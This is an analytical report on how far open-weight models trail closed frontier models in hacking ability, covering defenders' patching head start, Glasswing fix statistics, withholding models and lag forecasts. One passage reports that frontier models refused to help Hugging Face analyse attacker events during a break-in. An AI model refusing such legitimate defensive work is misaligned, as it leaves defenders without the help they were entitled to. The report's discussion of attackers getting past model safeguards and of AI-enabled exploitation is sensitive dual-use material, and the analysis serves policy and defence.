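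ARTEX is a harness, not a model, so Storm-0940's use of it doesn't show whether the model behind it was open-weight or closed. Timing alone is no reason to connect the campaign to GLM-5.3, even though the campaign was under way within weeks of that model's release.

Public evidence probably understates the use of open-weight models. Developers have no logs of how people use downloaded models, and investigators can usually see what an attacker did to the victim's machines but not which model suggested it. OALABS could name the models in its case only because it had the hacker's files.

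The lack of cases publicly tied to GLM-5.3 is therefore weak evidence that attackers aren't using it. If investigators could identify and publicly name the model in 1% of the attacks that used it, the chance of seeing no public case after 100 such attacks would be 37%. Nobody knows the real percentage. Asking incident responders to record any model files, prompts or agent logs they recover would give a better estimate, even if the victims remained anonymous.

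### Where frontier ability still matters

Some targets remain beyond open-weight models. GLM-5.3 couldn't break Chrome in Epoch AI's tests, while OpenAI's newest models have solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. An attacker trying to break into a bank's internal systems or a government network may need a model as capable as OpenAI's newest, and a way to avoid detection. For these targets, a delay of a few months before open-weight models reach that level could prevent serious harm.

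Stronger models also make it easier to attack many targets. Against 2,000 networks as easy to attack as AISI's simulated company network, an attacker would succeed at least 1,200 times with the best closed models and about 200 times with Kimi K3. These numbers are only illustrative, because real networks vary and some have people watching them. A weak model may also be no cheaper for the same results, as GLM-5.3's cost per bug on Windows showed.

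An attacker can sometimes avoid a hardened target's defences by going through a supplier. Storm-0940 reached its victims' accounts through an application they already trusted. If several suppliers have access to an organisation's systems, an attacker needs no more capability than it takes to break into the easiest one. A bank that could resist a direct attack using GLM-5.3 may therefore still be exposed through a small contractor with old software.

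## From capability lag to defender head start

People usually treat the capability lag as the most time defenders can have to find and repair flaws before attackers get an equally good model. If defenders get a strong closed model in April and no attacker has an equally good one until August, defenders have at most about four months. AISI calls the lag a "preparation time", and Fasano and colleagues write that Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start before attackers had comparable models. But a fix protects people only once they have installed it, so the usable time is often much shorter than the lag.

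### The head-start formula

For a single flaw, the usable head start is:

A − D − (find + confirm + fix + install)

A is the earliest date attackers gain equal ability, and D is the date defenders get access. The times in brackets are how long it takes to find the flaw, confirm it is real, write a fix and get it onto users' machines. If the result is positive, users are protected that many days before attackers catch up, and if it is negative, they stay exposed for that many days afterwards.

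Suppose the researcher in the invented Tern example got a strong model on 1 March and found the flaw the same day, and attackers got an equally good model on 1 May. The lag was 61 days for the messaging app, the hospital and the printers. The messaging app updated its users on 16 April, 15 days before the attackers got their model. The hospital installed the fix in June, so it was exposed for at least a month, and the printers were exposed permanently.

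None of the times in brackets can be negative, so the usable head start can't exceed A − D. The lag is therefore an upper limit on the head start if defenders get the model no earlier than its official release and attackers have to wait for an open-weight model to match it, but neither condition fully held in 2026.

### Browsers, servers and embedded devices

Z.ai put GLM-5.3's weights on Hugging Face on 28 August, as KIberblick's article *GLM-5.3* confirms. That was 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Organisations that joined Glasswing later had a shorter head start. Mosk reports that Anthropic extended access to roughly 150 more on 2 June, 87 days before the release.

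Published repair times are approximate. Anthropic said in May that a serious bug takes about two weeks to fix on average, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. The usual 45-day wait between a patch and the publication of details is a rough indication of how long installation takes, because Anthropic says it is meant to give users time to update. Firefox releases updates weekly.

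The table uses these figures and two assumptions: finding and confirming a flaw takes 30 days, and a slow-to-patch embedded device, such as a router or printer, takes six months to receive a fix. The last two columns give the usable head start in days.

| Product | Find and confirm | Fix | Install | Access from 7 April | Access from 2 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser with weekly updates | 30 | 14 | 7 | 92 | 36 |
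| Server updated 45 days after the fix | 30 | 14 | 45 | 54 | −2 |
| The same server, if the fix takes 90 days | 30 | 90 | 45 | −22 | −78 |
| Embedded device updated after six months | 30 | 14 | 180 | −81 | −137 |
| Embedded device with no updates | 30 | 14 | Never | Never protected | Never protected |

On these figures, browsers have ample time to be patched, and so do servers if both the maintainers and the administrators act quickly. With access from April and a fix in 14 days, 99 days remained for installation. Most embedded devices that are slow to update would have missed that deadline.

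The two-week repair time is probably too short. When Anthropic gave that figure, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. If the average covered only finished repairs, it left out the slow ones. Mosk cites a study of flaws that attackers were already exploiting, which stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 after someone detected the attack. Vendors have a strong reason to hurry in such cases, so a volunteer project with a long queue may well take more than 34 days. Using 34 days instead of 14 would reduce most of the results in the table by 20 days.

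Even for browsers, the 92 days apply only to flaws that someone found. Defenders had no head start on a Firefox sandbox escape that GLM-5.3 found, because Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, 60 days after the model's weights came out.

A flaw in wolfSSL shows why embedded devices are so slow to get patches. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* describes wolfSSL as an encryption library used by billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an exploit that could let an attacker forge certificates and run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The library's maintainers had patched the flaw by late May, but a device that contains a copy of the library gets the fix only after the manufacturer puts the new version into its own software and the owner installs it.

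### How many reported flaws had fixes

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The table combines the dashboard's figures with two earlier counts, one from Garrity and one that Openwall (2026), a security site, copied from the dashboard in May.

| Date in 2026 | Days since 7 April | Reported to maintainers | Known fixes | Share fixed |
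|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 45 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| About early September | About 150 | About 2,550 | 202 or 421 | 8% or 17% |
| 2 November | 209 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The September count is the closest in time to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. By then, maintainers had fixed at most about a sixth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and about 90% of the model's findings had not reached a maintainer. The usable head start was therefore already negative for most of these flaws, regardless of how long patches take to install.

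In May, Anthropic could point out that the usual 90 days for preparing a fix had not passed, but by November they had. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by 22 May. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws in those reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known fix after more than five months. Some of the reports were probably mistaken, since Anthropic had sent over 1,100 without an independent check.

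A shortage of people explains much of the low number of fixes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Anthropic says the bottleneck is human capacity to check reports and to write and deploy patches. By November its models had found 37,966 possible flaws, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) treated the low number of fixes as suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding details.

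Between May and November, maintainers received about 21 new reports a day and fixed about three. At that pace, the reports still open on 2 November would take almost four years to clear, although some will turn out to be false or too minor to fix.

These figures cover only Anthropic's scan of open-source projects. Glasswing's partners were working on their own products with paid staff, and Mosk found that vendors with access fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. But neither Mosk's data nor Anthropic's dashboard shows when users installed the fixes.

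### Why the lag can be too generous

Attackers don't always need a model as good as the defenders', because older models can exploit some known flaws in unpatched software. If an operator takes 45 days to install a published fix, the server is at risk during that time even if the best open-weight model is still well behind the frontier. For devices that never get updates, finding and publishing a flaw could increase the risk.

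A rival closed model can also arrive first, as GPT-5.5 did after sixteen days. If that model was capable enough for the job and an attacker could get past its safeguards, even the browser in the table would have been 35 days too late.

A Chinese company may have produced another early match. Baptista and Chen report that the security company 360 said in June that its Tulongfeng system had reached Mythos-level ability at finding vulnerabilities, though nobody had independently verified this. If the claim was true and attackers had access to the system, the browser would still have been protected in time, but the server updated after 45 days would not have been.

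Findings can leak too, and someone who stole a list of unfixed flaws would not need a strong model to find them. Other people can also find the same flaws independently. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that others had already found at least some of them. VulnCheck warned in June that attackers might find and use other flaws still waiting in Anthropic's queue. A long queue therefore uses up the head start even without a leak.

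Finally, defenders can lose access to frontier models. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get a licence before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Organisations in allied countries lost access without warning. The interruption would have shortened the head start of any defender relying on those models.

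### Why the lag can be too strict

Attackers also need time to adopt a new model. KIberblick puts the minimum hardware requirement for GLM-5.3 at 217 GB, far beyond an ordinary home computer. A suitable harness also matters, and a criminal group could easily have the same trouble with settings that Japan's AI Safety Institute had at first.

If attackers needed 30 days to get the model working, every result in the table would improve by 30 days. The server with the 90-day repair would go from 22 days late to eight days early. But the delay may be very short for a well-funded group that already has a harness and only has to swap in a new model.

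Some defenders also started before the official date. Three extra weeks would have given them 164 days instead of 143.

A late fix is still useful. If the server in the third row gets its fix 22 days after attackers catch up, it is exposed for those 22 days, but without the early search the flaw might have stayed there for years. An attacker who gets GLM-5.3 in August can't use a flaw that everyone has already repaired, however good the model is.

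Defenders may also keep a better model than attackers. By the time GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, Anthropic had released Mythos 5. A software company with access to the newer model could look for flaws that GLM-5.3 would miss, and check new code before shipping it. This advantage can last as long as frontier models stay ahead, but it doesn't help a hospital that can't install the resulting fixes.

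The lag is therefore only a rough upper limit on defenders' head start. It probably overstated the head start for small organisations and for devices that are slow to receive updates, where defenders got late access or none and were already exposed to attacks using weaker models. It may have understated the head start for browser makers in the first Glasswing group, because they started early, can update users quickly and still have access to stronger models.

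### Who Does Withholding Delay?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) questions the idea that withholding a model delays everyone equally. A state agency might steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through an intermediary or use a rival foreign model. A small software project usually has fewer options, so withholding could delay it longer than the agency.

Commey assumes that skilled attackers find an adequate substitute at rate λ_S and defenders without access find one at rate λ_D. A group with rate λ waits 1/λ years on average, and its chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add, so each new route shortens the expected wait.

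In Commey's main example, skilled attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ_S = 0.95 per year and defenders at λ_D = 0.70, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, 61% of skilled attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of defenders. An immediate public release would have given the model to the other 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders, so it would have helped a larger share of defenders. Commey proves that, if the model is equally useful to both groups, release adds more to the defenders' side whenever skilled attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do.

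That doesn't settle whether to release the model, because less skilled attackers might have no other way to get such an ability and would gain almost all of it from a public release. A developer also can't recall the weights if the release causes harm.

The model also covers staged release. Selected defenders get access at once and take a random time to put protection in place, at rate μ. The public release follows after τ years. The chance that a typical defender finishes before both the public release and the attackers' first substitute is:

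μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

Commey's example sets μ at 2.5, so protection takes 146 days on average. With a window of 143 days, the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3's weights, the formula gives a 54% chance that the defender finishes in time. If protection took a year on average, the chance would fall to 27%. Faster repair can help more than a longer delay, because even keeping the model private forever would raise the 54% only to 72%, as some attackers would find a substitute before the defender finished.

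These percentages are illustrative because Commey chose the rates rather than estimating them from data. The formula also treats protection as a single event, while a real company has thousands of systems that it updates at different times.

Commey then compares the total benefits and harms of four policies: keeping the model under controlled access, giving it to defenders first, releasing the weights with safeguards, and releasing them with minimal restrictions. In the main example, the defenders-first policy narrowly beats immediate release with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, release with safeguards ranks highest in 43.6%, defenders-first in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

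These shares are not probabilities that each policy is right. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, controlled access came first in 32.3% of cases, about as often as release with safeguards. The analysis is useful mainly for showing which facts would change the ranking. Controlled access does better when casual misuse is severe and skilled attackers are slow to find substitutes, and open release does better when many independent defenders can turn the model into working protection.

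Commey also warns against treating measured lags as these waiting times. AISI's four to seven months is the gap between two models' release dates. It doesn't measure how long an attacker needs to obtain a usable substitute, or how long it takes until an actual attack. For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors for running Kimi K3, so many people who could download the model in July couldn't run it. Someone with a stolen account on a closed service might not have needed to wait for it.

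The same distinction applies to defenders. Hugging Face had access to frontier models but could not use them to analyse the more than 17,000 attacker events recorded during the break-in, because the models refused the work.

Commey recommends tying the length of a defenders-first period to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of a fixed number of months. That would require better records of what happens after a flaw is found. The US government's Gold Eagle clearing house, announced in July, checks and prioritises AI-assisted findings and passes them to defenders, but the announcement gave no repair times. Anthropic says it will steadily shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patches. Software makers could help by publishing how many users have installed each security fix after 7, 45 and 90 days, figures that would replace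 the weakest assumptions in the table.

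## Whether the lag is shrinking

Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier in hacking ability fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to about 4–7 months by mid-2026. Estimates since then show no clear trend. Much of the fall may have come from faster progress at the frontier. If so, open-weight models now take less time to match a given frontier model, but the gap in ability is no smaller.

### The estimates in order

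In order of publication, the estimates of the lag for 2026 are 5.7 months early in the year, 4 to 7 months in July and 6 to 7 months in autumn. The autumn figure, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates to 16 October, is higher mostly because of how the lag was counted. When GLM-5.3's weights were released, the lag was about 4.7 months.

The measurement date matters just as much for GLM-5.2. It was 4.3 months behind Claude Opus 4.6 when its weights appeared in June, and 6.7 months behind when GLM-5.3's weights appeared. Two careful testers could therefore report lags more than two months apart just because they measured on different days.

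In 2026, GLM-5 trailed the frontier by 5.7 months at its release in February, DeepSeek V4-Pro by 5 in April, GLM-5.2 by 4.3 in June and GLM-5.3 by 4.7 in August. Each figure covers one model, and the figures come from several testers who used different tasks. They differ by at most 1.4 months, which is too little to establish a trend when Epoch AI's confidence range for Claude Mythos Preview's lead over the earlier trend was ten months wide.

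The comparison with 2025 is better because AISI made both measurements and describes the tests as similar. But the 2026 range covers only two models, and AISI hasn't disclosed how many the 2025 range covers. The upper end of the 2026 range also comes from simulated networks, and AISI doesn't say whether the 2025 range includes those. If the 2025 range covers only short tasks, the fair comparison is 6 to 10 months in 2025 against 4 to 5 in 2026, which is a larger fall than the full ranges show.

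The lag in general ability has not fallen in the same way. Epoch AI put the average at three months in October 2025, and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) describes the newer figure as slightly larger. The gap in score grew from about 7 points to 8, but Epoch AI recalculated its index in between. OpenAI's o3 scores 144 in the older data and 147 in the newer, while GPT-5 stays at about 150, so points in the two versions aren't quite comparable. Raschka's general lags go up and down, from 71 days in July 2024 to 130 in January 2025, 95 in July 2026 and 64 in November.

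Cloutier and colleagues think the gap moves in cycles. A frontier company makes an advance and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. They divide the history of language models into three eras, which they call early scaling, reasoning and agentic, and find that open models matched the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the era before. The pattern is striking, but it rests on only two halvings. Matching the first closed model of an era is also easier than matching the frontier, because newer closed models have usually surpassed that first model by the time an open one matches it.

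Training on public test questions could make all these lags look shorter than they are. It is less likely to explain why they have shrunk, since Ihle found much the same trend over time on private and public benchmarks, even though the lags on private benchmarks were almost twice as long.

### Two ways for a lag to get shorter

The lag equals D × log₂ R, where D is the frontier's doubling time and R is the ratio of the frontier's time horizon to the open-weight model's. The lag can shrink because open-weight models get closer to the frontier in ability, which lowers R, or because the frontier advances faster, which lowers D, so the same ratio corresponds to less time.

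Suppose the best open-weight model can always handle tasks half as long as the best closed model can. R is then 2, and the lag equals the doubling time, D. If D falls from 8 months to 4.7, so does the lag, even though the open-weight model still handles tasks only half as long. Eight months is the middle of AISI's range for 2025, and 4.7 months is GLM-5.3's lag at release, so faster progress at the frontier could explain the whole change.

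Defenders have less time to fix known flaws in either case. The cause matters more for what they can do with a frontier model. If R is unchanged, their model is still as far ahead of the attackers' model as before and can find flaws that the attackers' model would miss.

### How fast the frontier has moved

AISI cut its estimate of the frontier's doubling time on cyber tasks from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

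Other measurements of the pace of progress vary. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports Lyptus's doubling time for task length as 9.8 months since 2019, but 5.7 months for models since 2024. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one eighteen months earlier. At that rate, the number of steps completed doubles about every seven months.

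| Source | Period | What grew | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus | Since 2019 | Cyber time horizon | 9.8 |
| Lyptus | Since 2024 | Cyber time horizon | 5.7 |
| AISI, November 2025 | Not stated | Cyber time horizon | 8 |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | Cyber time horizon | 4.7 |
| METR's data, analysed by AISI | Since late 2024 | Software time horizon | 4.2 |
| NCSC | 18 months to early 2026 | Steps in a simulated attack | About 7 |

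AISI's tasks may no longer be hard enough to show whether the pace has changed again. The longest takes an expert 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time within AISI's token limit, and the sixth every time without it. With no limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

### Which doubling time to use for 2025

Whether open-weight models got closer to the frontier in ability depends heavily on which of AISI's two doubling times applies to 2025. The table gives R, the ratio of the frontier's task length to that of open-weight models.

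| Lag | R if D is 8 months | R if D is 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 months (models from 2025) | 1.7 to 2.4 | 2.4 to 4.4 |
| 4 to 7 months (models from 2026) | 1.4 to 1.8 | 1.8 to 2.8 |

Whether open-weight models are catching up in ability depends on D, the number of months frontier ability takes to double. If D fell from 8 months in 2025 to 4.7 in 2026, then R, the ratio of frontier to open-weight ability, rose from 1.7–2.4 to 1.8–2.8. Open-weight models would then have fallen slightly further behind in ability even though their lag in months shrank. If D was 4.7 months throughout, R fell from 2.4–4.4 to 1.8–2.8, and open-weight models got closer in ability too.

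The 4.7-month estimate is newer, and AISI fitted it to models from late 2024 onwards, which covers most of the relevant period. But if progress sped up only towards the end of 2025, that fit averages a slow stretch with a fast one. Some of the lags also reach back before the fitted period. For example, an open-weight model from January 2025 that was 6 to 10 months behind matched a closed model from between March and July 2024. The right value for 2025 is probably between the two estimates.

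The figures for 2026 have a bigger problem, because the frontier jumped well above the 4.7-month trend in April. Using its cyber index, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which came out two months before Mythos Preview. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend, Mythos Preview was about nine months of normal progress ahead of GLM-5.2, and R was 2^(9/4.7), or about 3.8. Epoch AI's confidence range for the seven-month estimate is 3 to 13 months, which gives an R of about 2 to 9. This check is rough because it mixes two testers' scales, but it suggests that the table's range of 1.8 to 2.8 is too low for June 2026.

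There is fairly good evidence that the lag in months has fallen since 2025, but only weak evidence that open-weight models have got closer to closed models in ability. Woodward and Rogoyski call the gap "real but narrowing" after describing the July test in which Kimi K3 beat the best earlier open-weight model on ExploitBench. That result shows that open-weight models have improved, but the gap narrows only if closed models improve more slowly over the same period.

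ExploitBench scores from the following weeks show how quickly the gap can change. In July, Kimi K3 scored 44 points below the leading American models' average of 76.2%. When GLM-5.3's weights came out on 28 August, Z.ai reported that it scored 24 points below the best closed model. Six days later, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra with a score of 100%, which widened the gap again to about 46 points. The developers and institutes ran these tests differently, but that is unlikely to explain swings of 20 points.

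### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

Having fewer chips should hold Chinese developers back. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the 11 November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, and that the amount added each quarter doubles about every nine months. If those shares held steady, China would be adding in any quarter what the United States added about 26 months earlier. The measured lags are far shorter, so Chinese developers must be getting similar ability from much less computing, whether by copying, using published research or concentrating on fewer models. The gap in computing might matter more if frontier companies find ways to turn extra chips into hacking ability that others can't easily imitate.

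Post-training, by contrast, probably helps narrow the lag. A developer with a good base model can respond to a new closed model within months. Z.ai took two months to get from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro a hundred days after Kimi K3, using the same base with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). American companies can also improve their models this way, but post-training probably helps the follower more, because the follower already knows that the ability is achievable.

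Moonshot handled that training differently from Z.ai. It removed cyber-related data and practice environments from its new Kimi model's training while keeping general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). It also said it aims not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

If "absolute frontier" means the best of any model, Moonshot could keep its promise and still release a model as capable as Mythos Preview, because an open-weight model that matches a closed one five months later does not extend the frontier. The removal may also have only a temporary effect. Someone with enough computing power could give the downloaded model the practice that Moonshot left out, and GLM-5.3's progress suggests that such practice can work quickly. For now, though, the removal keeps one strong general model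 from competing in hacking and leaves Z.ai with the open-weight lead.

In October the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find vulnerabilities. The draft was still open for comment when Moonshot made its announcement. The rules could lengthen the lag outside China if officials treated publishing a model's weights as an export, but officials could not retrieve the copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have.

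If Chinese developers stopped publishing their models, American open-weight models would not immediately replace them. On 3 December Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier in general ability on Raschka's measure, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Losing the Chinese models would have added almost three months to the general lag on that day. The lag currently depends on what a handful of companies decide to publish, so extrapolating from past figures is risky.

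Rules that apply only to closed models could shorten the lag. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk covers certain closed models but so far no open ones. A review that delays a closed model's release by a month takes a month off the time between that release and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run could also take about 1.4 months off the lag behind the resulting model, if no other company reaches the same capability first and open-weight developers don't slow down.

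Progress in the trailing models might slow, because some of them learn from closed models' outputs. If a closed model is released later, their developers get access to its outputs later. Anthropic also says its new safeguards have already cut the data that copiers can collect by at least 90%. How much this lengthens the lag depends on how much copying improved the trailing models' hacking ability, which is uncertain.

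Measuring the lag from public releases understates it, because companies have models before they release them publicly. Google, for example, gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, so counting from the public release leaves out at least thirteen days. If companies start holding models back for longer, the measured lag will appear to shrink even if the abilities of the best open-weight and closed models don't change.

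### Forecasts that have come due

Few people have published dated forecasts of the lag. In April 2026 Chmura expected other developers to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within three to twelve months. GLM-5.3 arrived after 4.7 months, within that range. GPT-5.5 arrived after sixteen days, earlier than Chmura forecast, if equal performance on short tasks and weakly defended networks counts as comparable.

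Anthropic also predicted that the ability would spread, and Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that it had. The prediction was right, but it gave no date, so it could hardly have failed. In July AISI declined to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jumps. Within about six weeks, one open-weight model had repeated the jump in building exploits.

Z.ai set the clearest public target. In June its founder, Jie Tang, said the company would probably have an open-source model that rivals Anthropic's Fable, then at Fable 5, before the end of the year, Axios reported. On general ability, an open-weight model had passed Fable 5 by 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka matches to the newer Fable 5.1. Amazon Ergo matched Fable 5 on 1 December.

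Neither of those is a Z.ai model, so Tang was right about the timing for open-weight models in general, but Z.ai still has until 31 December to meet the target itself. In hacking, the target has been only partly met. GLM-5.3 matched Fable 5 at reproducing known flaws in August but was 24 points behind it on ExploitBench.

### When an open-weight model might match GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is a good test for the next forecast because it has a clear release date, 3 September 2026, and was far ahead of every open-weight model in October. An open-weight model should count as matching it if its score on Epoch AI's cyber index is within the margin of error of GPT-6 Astra's 171 and it solves Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, in most of its runs. ExploitBench is less useful here because GPT-6 Astra has the maximum score.

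The table gives the date of a match for three possible lags. The dividing lines in the last column fall halfway between the dates.

| Lag | Expected match | Earlier lag it resembles | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Early January 2027 | GLM-5.2 on short tasks | No match by mid-February |
| 7 months | Early April 2027 | GLM-5.2 on simulated networks | A match before mid-February, or none by mid-May |
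| 10 months | Early July 2027 | The slowest models of 2025 | A match before mid-May, or none by the end of September |

A qualifying model counts from the day its weights are released, even if its test results follow some weeks later. If no open-weight model qualifies by the end of September 2027, the lag behind GPT-6 Astra will be more than a year, and none of the recent estimates will have predicted it well.

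Scores on the cyber index offer a rough check on these dates. Closed models rose from GPT-5.4's 157 in early March to 171 in early September, or about 2.3 points a month. GLM-5.3 scored 160, so open-weight models need another 11 points to reach 171. Counting from 28 August, they would get there in about mid-January at the closed models' pace, a lag of four and a half months. At half that pace, they would get there in about June, a lag of nine months. The closed models' pace includes the April jump, so it may be hard to sustain.

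Seven months seems the best single guess. The shorter lags come mainly from short tasks and from exploits for one program. The definition of a match used here includes a long attack, and open-weight models have been further behind on those. Moonshot has also stepped back from hacking ability, so a match by January would probably have to come from Z.ai. An open-weight model could well reach an index score near 171 before it solves Zero Energy. It would then be level with GPT-6 Astra on most benchmarks but still unable to complete the hardest attacks.
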